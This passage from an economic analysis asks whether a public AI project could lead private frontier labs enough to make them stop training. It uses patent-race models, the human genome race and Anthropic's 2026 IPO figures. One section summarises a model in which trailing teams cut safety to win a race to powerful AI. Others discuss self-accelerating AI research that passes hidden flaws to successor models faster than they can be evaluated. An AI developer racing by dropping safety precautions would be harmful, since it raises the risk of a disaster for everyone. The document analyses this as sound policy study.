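Celera's subscriptions brought in money for a few years, mostly from drug companies and research institutions, but it was hard to build a large business on data that overlapped so much with a free database. In 2001 the company bought a drug developer. Venter left the presidency in January 2002 as Celera turned to developing medicines, and a sister company took over selling the database. The public project announced a finished sequence in April 2003. Two years later Celera ended the subscriptions and gave its data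 to the public archive.

### Which outcome the public side achieved

The Human Genome Project won the market, if measured by use of the sequence rather than revenue. It did not have a clear lead when the race ended in June 2000, and it produced its better, finished version only after Celera had changed direction. It also achieved a kind of exit, since Celera stopped selling the genome, but only after Celera had finished its own draft. Neither the faster public schedule nor the fall in Celera's share price stopped the company from racing. An exit of this kind would come too late for a government that wants private labs to stop before they build a dangerous model.

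The free data worked so well because the genome project had to produce its result only once. A biologist who had an accurate copy of a gene's sequence in 2003 had no reason to pay for a newer one the next year. AI models, however, keep improving. If a public project had published the best model in January 2025, private labs could have offered customers something better within months, since the typical leader on Epoch's index in that period lasted only about seven weeks. A public AI project would have to keep producing new models, each probably more expensive than the last.

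The public genome project also had a planned budget about ten times Celera's, although that budget covered much more than sequencing one genome. By contrast, a European AI laboratory with EFAI's resources would compete with companies that spend far more than it does.

Some AI work resembles sequencing the human genome in that it can be finished. Once a free model can sort a company's invoices without mistakes, a more capable model would offer little improvement, so a public project could permanently take such work from private labs.

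## When a trailing competitor gives up, according to race theory

Since around 1980, economists have studied how far behind a competitor must be before it stops paying for research. They have mostly modelled patent races, in which several firms pay for research, the first to finish gets a patent and the others get nothing. The answer depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In some models a one-day head start is enough to make the other firm quit, while in others a trailing firm never quits.

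### Why a small lead can end a race

Suppose two labs compete for one prize worth 10. The leader needs two more steps to finish and the follower needs three. Each step costs 3 and takes a month, progress is certain, and each lab can see the other's position. If the follower were alone, it would spend 9 to win 10. If the leader kept going, the follower would spend 6 over two months and get nothing, because the leader would finish first.

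The follower can predict whether the leader will keep going by reasoning backward from the end of the race. With one step left, the leader would pay 3 to win 10, so it would continue whatever the follower had done by then. With two steps left, it would pay 6 to win 10, and it knows that it will want to carry on the following month, so it would continue then too. The follower therefore quits before spending anything.

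A trailing firm may give up even when discovery depends partly on luck. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race in which a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with the time it has already spent on research. At first the expected gain is smaller than the cost, so early research is worthwhile only as preparation for later. One firm alone could make a profit, but two firms would lose money if both continued until one succeeded. The firm that started earlier is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against an active rival, and after that it won't quit. The other firm foresees this and drops out immediately, even if its chance of making the discovery was almost as high. Economists call this ε-preemption, after the symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

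The result depends on the market having room for only one firm. If both could make money while racing, the follower would have no reason to leave, however far behind it was.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that who wins depends on how much each side values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress, as well as its distance from the finish. A public project might value a model more than any company does and be willing to wait longer for the benefits, but build it less efficiently. They also found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition makes it hurry only in the first stage, if at all.

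### Chance breakthroughs

Now suppose that each month of work gives the follower some chance of a breakthrough, a new method that takes it straight to the finish. The leader still needs two months, so a breakthrough in the first month would win the prize. Trying for one month costs 3 and is worthwhile if the chance of a breakthrough is above 30%. At 20%, the follower should quit even though it could still win.

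Fudenberg and colleagues study a two-stage version of the race, in which firms make a preliminary invention and then turn it into a patentable design. A firm that is behind can pass the leader by making the preliminary invention first, and the former leader may then quit. Depending on the costs and the odds, the follower drops out at the start, races for a limited time, or keeps going unless the leader completes the first stage early enough. To stay in the race, the follower needs a chance of becoming the favourite, not just a small chance of winning.

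AI research is similar when a new idea matters as much as the size of the training run. A lab with fewer processors could find the next idea first, and the leader would then have to catch up.

Trailing firms may also stay in the race but try less hard. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes a greater effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) shows the same pattern in a two-stage race, where both firms step up their research if the follower catches up. A large public lead could therefore slow private research even if no lab quit. But if a lab caught up, the race would probably become more intense than before.

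According to *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, a follower is also more likely than a leader to choose a risky line of research over a safer one that takes the same effort on average. Taking the risk makes sense when a close second is worth no more than a distant one. A government should be careful about writing off a lab whose latest models are poor, because the lab may have moved its money to a different method that has not produced anything yet.

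### Hidden progress

A follower can also catch up if the leader doesn't anticipate it. Suppose again that the prize is worth 10, but that each month a lab can take one step at a cost of 1 or two steps at a cost of 3. Each lab learns what the other did only when the month is over. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two. If both reach the finish in the same month, the lab that has made more progress in total wins, and if they are tied, each has an even chance of winning.

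If the leader takes the cheap single step, the follower can sprint and draw level, which gives it half a chance of winning 10 for a cost of 3. If the leader sprints as well, the follower has wasted its money. Each does worse if the other can predict its move, so both randomize. The leader takes the single step 60% of the time, which makes the follower's expected gain from sprinting zero (60% of 5, minus 3). The follower sprints 40% of the time and otherwise quits.

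Fudenberg and colleagues solve the general version of this game and find that a follower two or more steps behind always drops out. A follower one step behind may stay in, and tied rivals race hard if the finish is near enough. A larger prize makes close rivals race harder but does not bring back a follower that is two steps behind. As the delay before rivals see each other's work shrinks, followers drop out at smaller gaps, until they drop out whenever they are behind.

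Inspecting private labs' unreleased models would therefore also make it harder for a lab to catch up with a public leader unnoticed.

Secrecy about the leader's own work could instead keep a trailing rival in the race. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, suggests that a player who doesn't know its rival's costs may stay in because it still thinks it could win. A project that wants the labs to quit should let them see that it is ahead. It could let independent evaluators publish its best model's test results, which would reveal much less than releasing the model for the labs to copy from.

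### A second prize or another race

Suppose the first example also had a prize for finishing second. The follower needs to spend 9 to finish, so it stays in if the second prize is worth more than 9. A second prize of 4 would be too small for it to start. But if it had already taken two of its three steps, it would spend the last 3 to win the 4.

A lab that has nearly finished training a model will usually complete and sell it even if a public project has just released a better one, because the lab can't recover the money it has already spent. The public release has more influence on whether the lab funds its next model. A government couldn't tell whether its release had worked until the lab made that decision.

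The prospect of further races can also keep a follower in the current one. If the labs will compete for a new prize next year, the follower may accept a loss this year to keep its researchers together and learn from its mistakes. It loses 6 by running until the leader finishes, which is worthwhile if dropping out would leave it so far behind at the start of the next race that it would lose more than 6 in expected profit. But if each victory also gives the winner a head start in the next race, the follower has less reason to accept that loss.

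### Laggards that slow down without quitting

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models a race that never ends. Each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. When they are level, tougher competition leaves them with little profit, so they do more research to get ahead. A firm that is behind can only hope to draw level, and tougher competition makes being level less profitable, so it does less research.

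The laggard's rate of research is:

laggard's rate = √(h² + n² + 2π) − h − n

Here π is the leader's profit as a share of the industry's sales, and h is the rate at which the laggard catches up by copying, without paying for research. Level firms do research at the rate n = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h, where Δ measures competition and runs from 0.5 (the level firms split the leader's profit) to 1 (they compete it all away). If π is 0.5 and h is 0.1, increasing Δ from 0.5 to 1 raises the level firms' research rate from 0.61 to 0.90 and lowers the laggard's from 0.46 to 0.35.

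The trailing competitor does about a quarter less research, but it doesn't stop. Even when catching up would earn it nothing, it continues because it could then pull ahead. A public project that gave away its model would remove much of the profit from catching up. To make a lab exit, the project would probably also have to convince the lab that it could never get ahead.

Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 311 companies listed in London, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how small profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition and then fell, peaking near the middle of the range. The curve had a similar shape when they used privatisations, the European single market and British competition rulings to isolate changes in competition that innovation hadn't caused. The productivity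 gap between the most productive firm and the rest was also wider in more competitive industries, as the model predicts.

This is good evidence that competition can discourage firms that are behind. It is weaker evidence about whether they exit, because the data are averages for whole industries such as brewing, steel and cars, and the model doesn't allow firms to leave.

Experiments with volunteers playing the firms also suggest that followers give up less readily than the theory predicts. Zizzo (2002) tested the 1987 model by Harris and Vickers in *Racing with uncertainty* and found that leaders did not invest more than followers that were moderately behind, and that the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap grew. As the theory predicts, however, players in Kassab and Xie's (2025) *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* made the most effort on average when they were tied.

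### Cutting safety to stay in the race

A trailing AI lab can also take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each have a fixed capability and choose a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that this AI works as intended. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

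A team that succeeds gets 1. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and measures how much the team minds losing. Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the best team is ahead of the second by a gap of Δ (not the Δ in Aghion's formula). To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ. It would then gain about s − Δ, compared with s × (1 − e) if it let the leader win. The two are equal when:

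s = Δ / e

With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6 before the second team finds it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. The leader can be completely safe only if the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

Research costs nothing in this model, so no team has a financial reason to quit. The model is still useful for a public project meant to slow down at dangerous moments, because it gives the lead at which the second team stops taking risks to win. A lead of 1 equals the most a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. A public project therefore needs a smaller lead if precautions slow teams down only a little, or if the private labs would not mind it winning. Sharing the benefits with those labs could improve safety as much as adding computing power.

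Armstrong and colleagues also found that the teams are safest when none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. This complicates the case for openness, because results that persuade a lab that is far behind to quit could make one that is close behind take more risks. If a government inspects private labs, it should avoid passing what it learns to their competitors.

### When the leader is public

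A public leader doesn't need to make a profit, which makes it harder to drive out. Suppose that in the first example the leader discovers that its two remaining steps will cost 6 each. A private leader would stop, because 12 is more than the prize, and the follower could then finish for 9. A government that valued the model at 20 would continue, so the follower would quit.

A government might even be able to drive out companies that are ahead of it. Fudenberg and colleagues note that if firms in their model of a race involving luck could commit to continuing no matter what, a less experienced firm could force out a more experienced one, because both would lose money if both stayed. They exclude such commitments because a firm would break them once continuing became unprofitable. A treaty or a long-term budget law could make a government's commitment more believable than a company's. But the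 strategy only works if the market can't support both competitors.

Economists have also modelled races between public and private firms, for example in *R&D competition between public and private sectors* (Ishibashi and Matsumura, 2006). An earlier paper, *Regulating Innovative Activity* (Delbono and Denicolò, 1991), models a winner-take-all race in which private firms spend too much because they duplicate each other's work. Delbono and Denicolò find that when one of two competitors is a public firm, both spend less than two private firms would. The innovation comes later, but society is better off.

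This is a good argument for a public competitor, but not for one that tries to overwhelm the labs with spending. The public firm in this model makes the race less intense and leaves its rival in business. The model also assumes that firms learn nothing from each other's research, but AI labs learn a great deal that way.

A public leader is vulnerable because politicians can cut its budget. Suppose that in the first example there is a vote on the budget after one month, and that a lab which quits can't come back. Staying in for that month costs the follower 3. If the politicians cut the funding, the follower spends another 6 and wins the prize of 10, gaining 4 from that point on. If they don't, it quits. Staying in is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a cut is above 75%. If the prize is worth 20 instead, the chance only has to be above about 21%. A public project therefore needs a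 more secure budget to make the follower quit when the market is more valuable.

If the lab can come back, it does even better to wait. It stops training, keeps a small team and returns if the vote on the public project's funding goes in its favor. This pause would look like an exit to outsiders.

A spending limit can undermine a public leader even if nobody cuts its budget. In Osborne's example, two players take turns and are each three steps from a prize worth between 6 and 7. One step costs 1, and two steps in one turn cost 4. The first player wins by taking one step at a time, for a total of 3. The second never moves because the first would respond to any challenge by taking two steps at once, raising its total spending to 5. A spending limit below 5 would rule out that response.

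If the first player can spend no more than 3, it can still pay for everything it would do if nobody challenged it, but it can't take two steps at once. The second player would now overtake it, so the first player gives up at the start and the second wins. Without the limit, the first player kept its rival out because it could spend another 2, even though it never expected to.

A public project whose budget covers only its planned training runs would be in the position of the first player. To discourage challengers, it needs a reserve it can use quickly, such as an option to rent more processors, and the labs need to know the reserve exists. A reserve does not guarantee that a rival will quit. In the genome race, the Wellcome Trust found extra money within days, but Celera carried on. EFAI is far from having such a reserve, since even its basic computing time is not yet guaranteed.

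### How well frontier AI fits the models

| Assumption behind an early exit | Does frontier AI meet it? | Effect on a trailing lab |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner gets a prize | No: several labs sell models at the same time | It can earn money from behind |
| The market can't support two competitors | Not at present for the largest labs, but often for start-ups | Large labs can stay, while small ones may have to leave |
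| Progress is certain | Partly: more computing power helps fairly reliably, but new methods are hard to predict | It may hope to leapfrog |
| Everyone sees the positions | No: labs use models internally before releasing them | It may catch up unnoticed, or not know how far behind it is |
| The race ends | Not for general models, though some narrow tasks can be finished | It can try again with the next model |
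| A lab that stops can't return | Partly: researchers leave, but a rich lab can hire others | It can wait for the leader to weaken |

Race theory fits small companies best. 01.AI's reasons for stopping were close to the follower's calculation in the first example. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep overtaking one another, and each can sell a model that isn't the best, so the theory gives little reason to expect that a small public lead would make them quit.

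That could change if AI systems take over most AI research. MacAskill and others worry that progress would then become very fast. If they are right, the first developer to reach that point might gain a lead that nobody could close, and frontier AI would become much more like a race for a single prize. A lab that was clearly behind would have good reason to quit, while one that was only slightly behind would have more reason than before to race and to cut its safety work to win.

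## Calculating the lead that would make private training pointless

A large lab can profit from a model that isn't the best on the market. To get such a lab to stop frontier training, a public project therefore has to make the lab's next model a bad investment. Whether it can depends mainly on how much the model costs to develop, how long the lab can sell it before customers get an equally good public one, and how much the lab would gain by overtaking the project.

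### Market lead and release delay

A capability lead takes no customers from a private lab until people can use the leading model. Assuming the private lab releases its models immediately, the public project's market lead is its capability lead minus its release delay. A project that is four months ahead and also releases immediately has a market lead of four months. If it holds the model back for eight months, its market lead is minus four months, so customers can buy an equally good private model four months before they get the public one.

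Anthropic may have been in this position in 2026. If its early Mythos Preview was already as good as GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic was 58 days ahead of OpenAI. But its release delay was 105 days, because it sold no model that good to the public until Fable 5. Its market lead would then have been minus 47 days, meaning that OpenAI could sell the best model on the market for 47 days.

### The training condition

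The calculation needs eight quantities. The values in the table are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cost of developing the lab's new model | $6 billion |
| m | Extra margin the model earns each month, after the cost of serving customers | $2 billion |
| W | Months the model would sell before a newer one replaces it | 6 |
| s | Share of the margin the lab keeps once an equal public model is available at cost | 0.2 |
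| L | The public project's capability lead, in months | 4 |
| R | The public project's release delay, in months | Varies |
| p | Chance that the lab's effort takes it past the project | Varies |
| G | Value to the lab of overtaking, beyond the sales already counted | Varies |

The lab sells without public competition for w months. This equals R − L, but it can't be less than 0 or more than W. A lab that cares only about money trains the model if:

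m × [w + s × (W − w)] + p × G > C

The first term is the margin from sales, which is the full amount for w months and then a fraction s of it for the rest of the model's life. (In the pricing condition for market share, s was instead an amount in euros.) The second term is the average gain from trying to take the lead.

### What prompt release does

Suppose first that the lab has no chance of overtaking. If the project releases its model immediately, w is 0 and the lab keeps a fifth of its margin for six months. It earns 2 × 0.2 × 6, or $2.4 billion, on a model that costs $6 billion, so it stops.

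If the project waits eight months to release its model, the lab earns $8 billion during four months without competition from it and another $0.8 billion in the two months after the public release. The total of $8.8 billion is well above the cost, so the lab trains, even though the project is just as far ahead as before.

The release delay at which the lab breaks even follows from the same formula. The lab needs this many months of unopposed sales:

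w = (C/m − s × W) / (1 − s)

With the illustrative figures, that is 2.25 months. A project with a four-month lead could therefore withhold its model for up to 6.25 months, perhaps to test it, and still make the lab's model unprofitable.

The result is sensitive to s. Even if the project released its model immediately, a lab that kept half its margin against an equal public model would earn $6 billion and break even. A project that gives away an excellent model but can't serve everyone who wants it might easily leave the labs that much of their margin.

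### What a longer lead adds

Once the lead is as long as the release delay, the lab has no unopposed sales left to lose. With immediate release, it earns $2.4 billion whether the project is four or twelve months ahead. A longer lead could still reduce s, because the project may have released an even better model by the time the lab's is ready, but the lab would lose at most the remaining $2.4 billion.

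Now suppose that overtaking the project would be worth $100 billion to the lab and that it has a 5% chance of doing so. That chance is worth $5 billion on average. Adding the $2.4 billion from sales, the lab expects $7.4 billion, which is more than the $6 billion cost of training, so it trains. It stops only when its chance falls below 3.6%, because the expected gain from overtaking the project is then less than the $3.6 billion that sales don't cover. If the lab earned nothing from sales, it would stop below 6%.

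Beyond the release delay, a longer lead works almost entirely by lowering p. Nobody has measured how quickly p falls as a lead grows. Suppose p is 20% when the project and the lab are level, and halves with every three months of lead. It then drops below 3.6% at a lead of about 7.4 months. If G is $200 billion, the lab continues until p is below 1.8%, so the project needs three more months of lead. Each further doubling of G adds another three months.

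These leads are long by recent standards. A lab's managers will also remember how quickly DeepSeek caught up with o1, and may think their own chance is well above 3.6%. Their opinion affects whether the lab keeps training, even if it is wrong.

A government can estimate G roughly from what investors think a lab is worth. *Anthropic Has No Moat*, a developer's blog post, quotes an estimate that Anthropic would be worth $1.27–1.41 trillion at the share price the company proposed for its stock market listing. If a clear lead over everyone else raised that value by a tenth, G would be about $130 billion, and the lab would stop only below 2.8%.

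### Anthropic's figures

The accounts in Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 are close to the illustrative figures. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, of which at most $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The article estimates that free access to Claude took at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

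Anthropic kept 85% of its $16.3 billion in revenue after serving costs, and 66% after also paying for marketing and the fees of partners that sell its models. That gives a monthly margin of $2.3 billion or $1.8 billion. The lower figure is better for m because partner fees rise with sales.

These totals cover all of Anthropic's models. The $5.93 billion also paid for experiments that led to no product, so it is best read as the cost of keeping the whole range up to date for six months. Some customers would have kept paying for older models even if Anthropic had released no new ones, so the new models added less margin than the total.

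Anthropic's most useful disclosure about W, quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1* from the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, is that model versions released in the six months to 30 September brought in more than 80% of its revenue from July to September. This supports a selling life of about six months, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic would lose 80% of its revenue if it skipped a release, because many of those customers had upgraded from an older Claude model. Without a new model to upgrade to, the number who left would depend on how good the alternatives were, and a strong public model would make that number much larger.

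Research costs include staff as well as computing. OnlyCFO calculates that Anthropic's gross margin in the first half would have been 55.5% if half of its research and development spending had counted as a cost of sales. That implies total research and development spending of about $9.7 billion.

Revenue also grew quickly after June. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for July through September. At the same 66%, m would have been about $3.7 billion a month. The nine-month total in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* implies that Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing in those three months, more than in the whole first half.

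The next table puts these figures into the break-even formula, with W at 6 and s at 0.2.

| What the lab compares | C, $ billion | m, $ billion | Unopposed months it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative figures | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| First-half computing for research, first-half margin | 5.9 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| All first-half research spending, first-half margin | 9.7 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| All first-half research spending, third-quarter margin | 9.7 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
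| Third-quarter computing for research (at two-thirds of the total, for six months), third-quarter margin | 13.0 | 3.7 | 2.9 |

Comparing first-half research with the third-quarter margin probably comes closest to the decision the company faced, because the company develops a model before selling it. In a fast-growing market, a model that looks barely worth its cost when work begins can pay for itself easily by the time it goes on sale. A public project should therefore use the margin it expects a few months ahead.

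Anthropic needs a lead of at least 1.8 months in every version of the calculation. If a public project released an equal model within seven weeks of Anthropic's, sales alone would not cover the cost of training, provided that the public model took 80% of the margin, which is a demanding assumption. If Anthropic kept half the margin, its first-half research would pay for itself at third-quarter margins even if the public model came out first.

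Competition between private labs has done far less damage than that so far. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (Kitson, 2026) lists collapsing prices and rivals that are catching up among the threats to the company, and reports a warning in its filing that the differences between models may narrow. Yet Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast in a quarter when, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, its models had compared poorly with OpenAI's for a while.

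### Whether a model earns back its cost

Frontier models don't always pay for themselves, even without a public competitor. Epoch AI estimated that sales of OpenAI's GPT-5 more than covered the cost of running it, but that the surplus probably didn't cover the cost of the research behind it before OpenAI replaced the model about four months later. Training such a model is worthwhile only if the lab expects something beyond that model's sales, such as growth or a chance to get ahead. OpenAI kept training models, so it must have expected some further benefit.

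Anthropic's accounts look better. Lorica (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO* that the company's revenue per dollar spent on computing and infrastructure rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million after paying to train new models, so revenue from existing models was covering the cost of their successors, at least briefly.

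Anthropic returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Part of this came from $2 billion in charges for an employee donation scheme, which are unrelated to whether models are profitable. The more relevant cause was $5 billion of short-term computing capacity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes this capacity as central to the loss. Anthropic says it costs significantly more than capacity bought under multi-year contracts.

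Neither quarter's accounts show whether a model earned back its cost. A lab's sales in a quarter come from models it has already developed, while its research spending pays for later ones. When spending is rising steeply, the accounts make past models look like worse investments than they were. A government that wants to know how close a lab is to stopping training would need the cost and income of each model, and labs don't publish these.

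### How a public release changes the lab's costs

The condition treats C as fixed, but a public project can raise or lower it. If the project announces an unexpected breakthrough, labs that want to respond quickly have to rent processors at short notice. If this raised the cost of the model from $6 billion to $8 billion, the lab would need three and a half months of unopposed sales instead of two and a quarter.

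Distilling the public model would instead make private training more worthwhile, because it saves a lab some research costs. With immediate release, a lab would keep training if copying cut its costs by more than 60%, to below the $2.4 billion it can earn from sales. Labs apparently pay a lot to copy models. OnlyCFO reports that Anthropic attributes 5–7% of its revenue this year to companies that use its products in breach of its policies. OnlyCFO thinks they do this mainly to improve their own models. If that share held in the first half, these companies paid Anthropic about $1 billion in that period.

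The public release can also make a lab's processors cheaper to use for training. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic runs all its work on a shared pool of machines and has had more demand than it can serve. Every processor it uses for research could be earning money from customers instead. If those customers moved to a public model, the lab would have little other use for the processors, and if it had to pay for them anyway, it would lose little by training on them. Prompt release could therefore reduce both the income from a new model and the real cost of building it, until the lab's contracts ran out.

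Finally, each lab that leaves makes the market more attractive for the others. Suppose three labs each earn a margin of $2 billion a month. If one exits and half its customers move to the other two, those two then earn $2.5 billion each and need only one and a half months of unopposed sales to break even. A release delay short enough to drive out one lab might therefore be too long to drive out the others.

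### When AI speeds up AI research

The calculation so far assumes steady progress. If AI systems take over much of AI research, a public lead might decide the race or make the labs compete harder.

The argument for the leader is that faster research widens its lead. Suppose the public project is four months ahead and has just built a model that makes its research 50% faster. By the time the lab gets the same speedup four months later, the project has made as much progress as it used to make in six months, so the lab is six months of old-speed work behind. A lucky idea worth five months of old-speed work would have put the lab ahead at the start, but it no longer would.

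However, the lead in time hasn't changed. The gap in capability has grown, but at its new speed the lab can do six months of old-speed work in four, so it still reaches each level four months after the project. To lengthen its lead, the project needs an advantage that the lab doesn't get four months later, such as extra processors.

The project also gives up much of this benefit if it releases the model, because the labs can then use it in their own research. Keeping the model private for eight months may increase the project's lead in capability, but with a four-month lead, the labs would make $8.8 billion in sales that an immediate release would have taken from them. The project could sell a version without the research skills, if anyone finds a way to separate them from the model's other skills.

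However, if self-accelerating research could decide the race permanently, overtaking the project might be worth $1 trillion instead of $100 billion. The lab would then continue until p, its chance of overtaking, fell below 0.36%. If p still halves with every three months of lead, the project needs a lead of about 17 months instead of 7.4.

Whether self-accelerating research helps the project depends on how much harder it makes overtaking. The necessary lead would stay the same despite the larger prize if p halved with about every 1.3 months of lead. If p falls faster than that, the project benefits, and a lead of a few months could be decisive. If it falls more slowly, the project needs a larger lead than before.

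A visible public lead might at first provoke racing. A lab could conclude from the project's results that self-accelerating research is close, and immediately raise its estimate of G. Its chance of overtaking falls only later, as the gap in capability grows. Until then, the lab has more reason to train than it had before the project succeeded, and less reason to wait, because a better opportunity may not come. A cheaper research process would further strengthen the incentive to train by lowering C.

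A government that wants the labs to exit therefore has a reason to establish its lead early, while the labs still think of the next model as an ordinary product. A project that first pulls ahead when everyone expects research to accelerate would need either a very long lead or an agreement with the labs.

### Evidence for a loop in 2026

Anthropic states in its amended filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Faster programming speeds up research by a smaller factor, because researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for processors and interpret the results. If programming took 40% of researchers' time and AI made it ten times as fast, the work as a whole would go about 1.6 times as fast.

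Anthropic also writes that it may soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress". UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says this estimate is about future models. Anthropic hasn't found that any current model exceeds the threshold, though it is still evaluating the data. It also admits that it has not always noticed immediately when its model development sped up significantly.

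According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warns that AI that improves itself could pass hidden flaws from one model to the next, and could produce models faster than the company can evaluate them. CBS News adds that AI can't yet improve itself in this way. The filing's warning is weak evidence about timing, because a company about to sell shares has reason to suggest that a breakthrough is near and a legal reason to list every danger it can think of.

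Outside measurements don't show a clear acceleration either, since Epoch AI's latest estimate of the yearly rise in its index is no higher than its earlier one. Anthropic spent more than four times as much on computing in the first nine months of 2026 as a year earlier, so AI assistance has not yet made research cheap. The evidence fits a loop that speeds up parts of the work better than a self-reinforcing one. But the index would show an acceleration only after a lab released the resulting models, and by then the lab could be several months into it.

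The labs' plans may matter more than the present evidence. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a bet on "closing the loop", his term for AI that improves its successors, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the bet fails. If he is right, Anthropic already puts a high value on G. A public project would have to persuade the company that it cannot close the loop itself, because proof that the loop works would only confirm the company's strategy.

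### Labs that train for mission or influence

Some labs would train at a loss because their leaders want to shape the technology. The condition can include this as an extra benefit B, the amount the lab would be willing to lose to stay at the frontier:

m × [w + s × (W − w)] + p × G + B > C

With immediate release and no chance of overtaking, the lab continues if B is more than $3.6 billion per model and somebody can pay the difference. A wealthy founder or a parent company with another business can cover it for years, but most start-ups can't.

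Anthropic's legal form gives its managers some room to act this way. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board, and a single share held by a company of the seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Outside shareholders therefore couldn't force Anthropic to stop training and rely on income from its existing models.

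Under the same structure, Anthropic could stop training while it was still profitable. A lab that exists to keep a careful developer at the frontier has less reason to be there if a public project fills that role well, so B could fall to zero or below. But B would rise if Anthropic's leaders thought the project was reckless or feared how the government would use the result, and a longer public lead might then alarm them into spending more.

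Influence can also have commercial value. For Google, B includes the value of not depending on a government for the models in its search engine and office software. Open weights would reduce this value because Google could run and adapt the public model on its own machines, but access that the government could withdraw would not reduce it.

For labs like these, the project's conduct may matter more than another few months of lead. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic won't slow development on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. A government could offer such a lab some assurance that its competitors will stop too, which a capability lead can't provide.

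## Testing whether investors would keep funding labs that trail

A lab that can't pay for its next model out of sales needs outside funding to keep training. Whether a public project's lead would cut off that funding depends on who provides it, because the labs' backers want different things.

### Who pays, and for what

Venture funds buy stakes in young companies, hoping that a few will become enormously valuable. Spark Capital put $75 million into Anthropic in 2023, and by October 2026 its stake was worth $7 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Anthropic’s IPO Stares Down a Wobbly AI Trade*. A fund usually has to pay back its own investors within about ten years, so it needs a buyer for its stake. A public project that led the field could make a profitable sale unlikely, and the fund would then have no reason to invest, even if the lab earned a modest income.

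Stock-market investors can sell within seconds, but this does the company little immediate harm. When a pension fund sells Anthropic shares, the buyer pays the fund, so Anthropic's bank balance doesn't change. A low share price hurts the company when it wants to sell new shares or pay its staff in them. Some shareholders don't judge the company. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* notes that MSCI is adding Anthropic to its main stock indexes, which should lead funds that copy those indexes to buy the shares.

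Google, Microsoft and Meta fund their own models with profits from their other businesses. Google and Amazon have also invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic, and they compete with it, sell it computing power and offer its models to their cloud customers. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through these two companies, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar. They could therefore make money from Anthropic even if its shares were a poor investment.

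Chip makers and cloud companies that invest in AI labs are partly paying for their own future orders. In November 2026, seven companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares. Kommersant's *Anthropic заявила о планах привлечь до $90 млрд на IPO* names them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or rent out computing power. Such suppliers have little reason to care who trains the best model. If a public project bought as many processors as the labs did, Nvidia could stop investing in the labs without losing any business.

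State investment funds also want a return, but they often want access to the technology too. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, is one of the partners expected to share the cost of OpenAI's Stargate data centres. A government that belonged to the public project might tell its fund to stop backing the project's rivals, while a government outside it might invest more than before to keep an alternative to the project in business.

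If a public project took the lead, venture funds would probably be the first to stop providing new money, especially to labs with few customers. The share prices of listed labs might fall sooner, but that would affect their funding only when they next sold shares. Suppliers would keep investing as long as the labs kept ordering from them, and technology companies that want their own models would probably keep investing the longest.

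### Funding for labs behind a private leader

Investors have often paid for labs that were behind. The table lists recent rounds and stock-market listings, with valuations for the private rounds.

| Lab | Date | Money raised | Valuation | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | No released model |
| Thinking Machines | July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | No released model |
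| Mistral | September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | Behind the leading American and Chinese labs |
| Reflection AI | October 2025 | $2 billion | $8 billion | No released frontier model |
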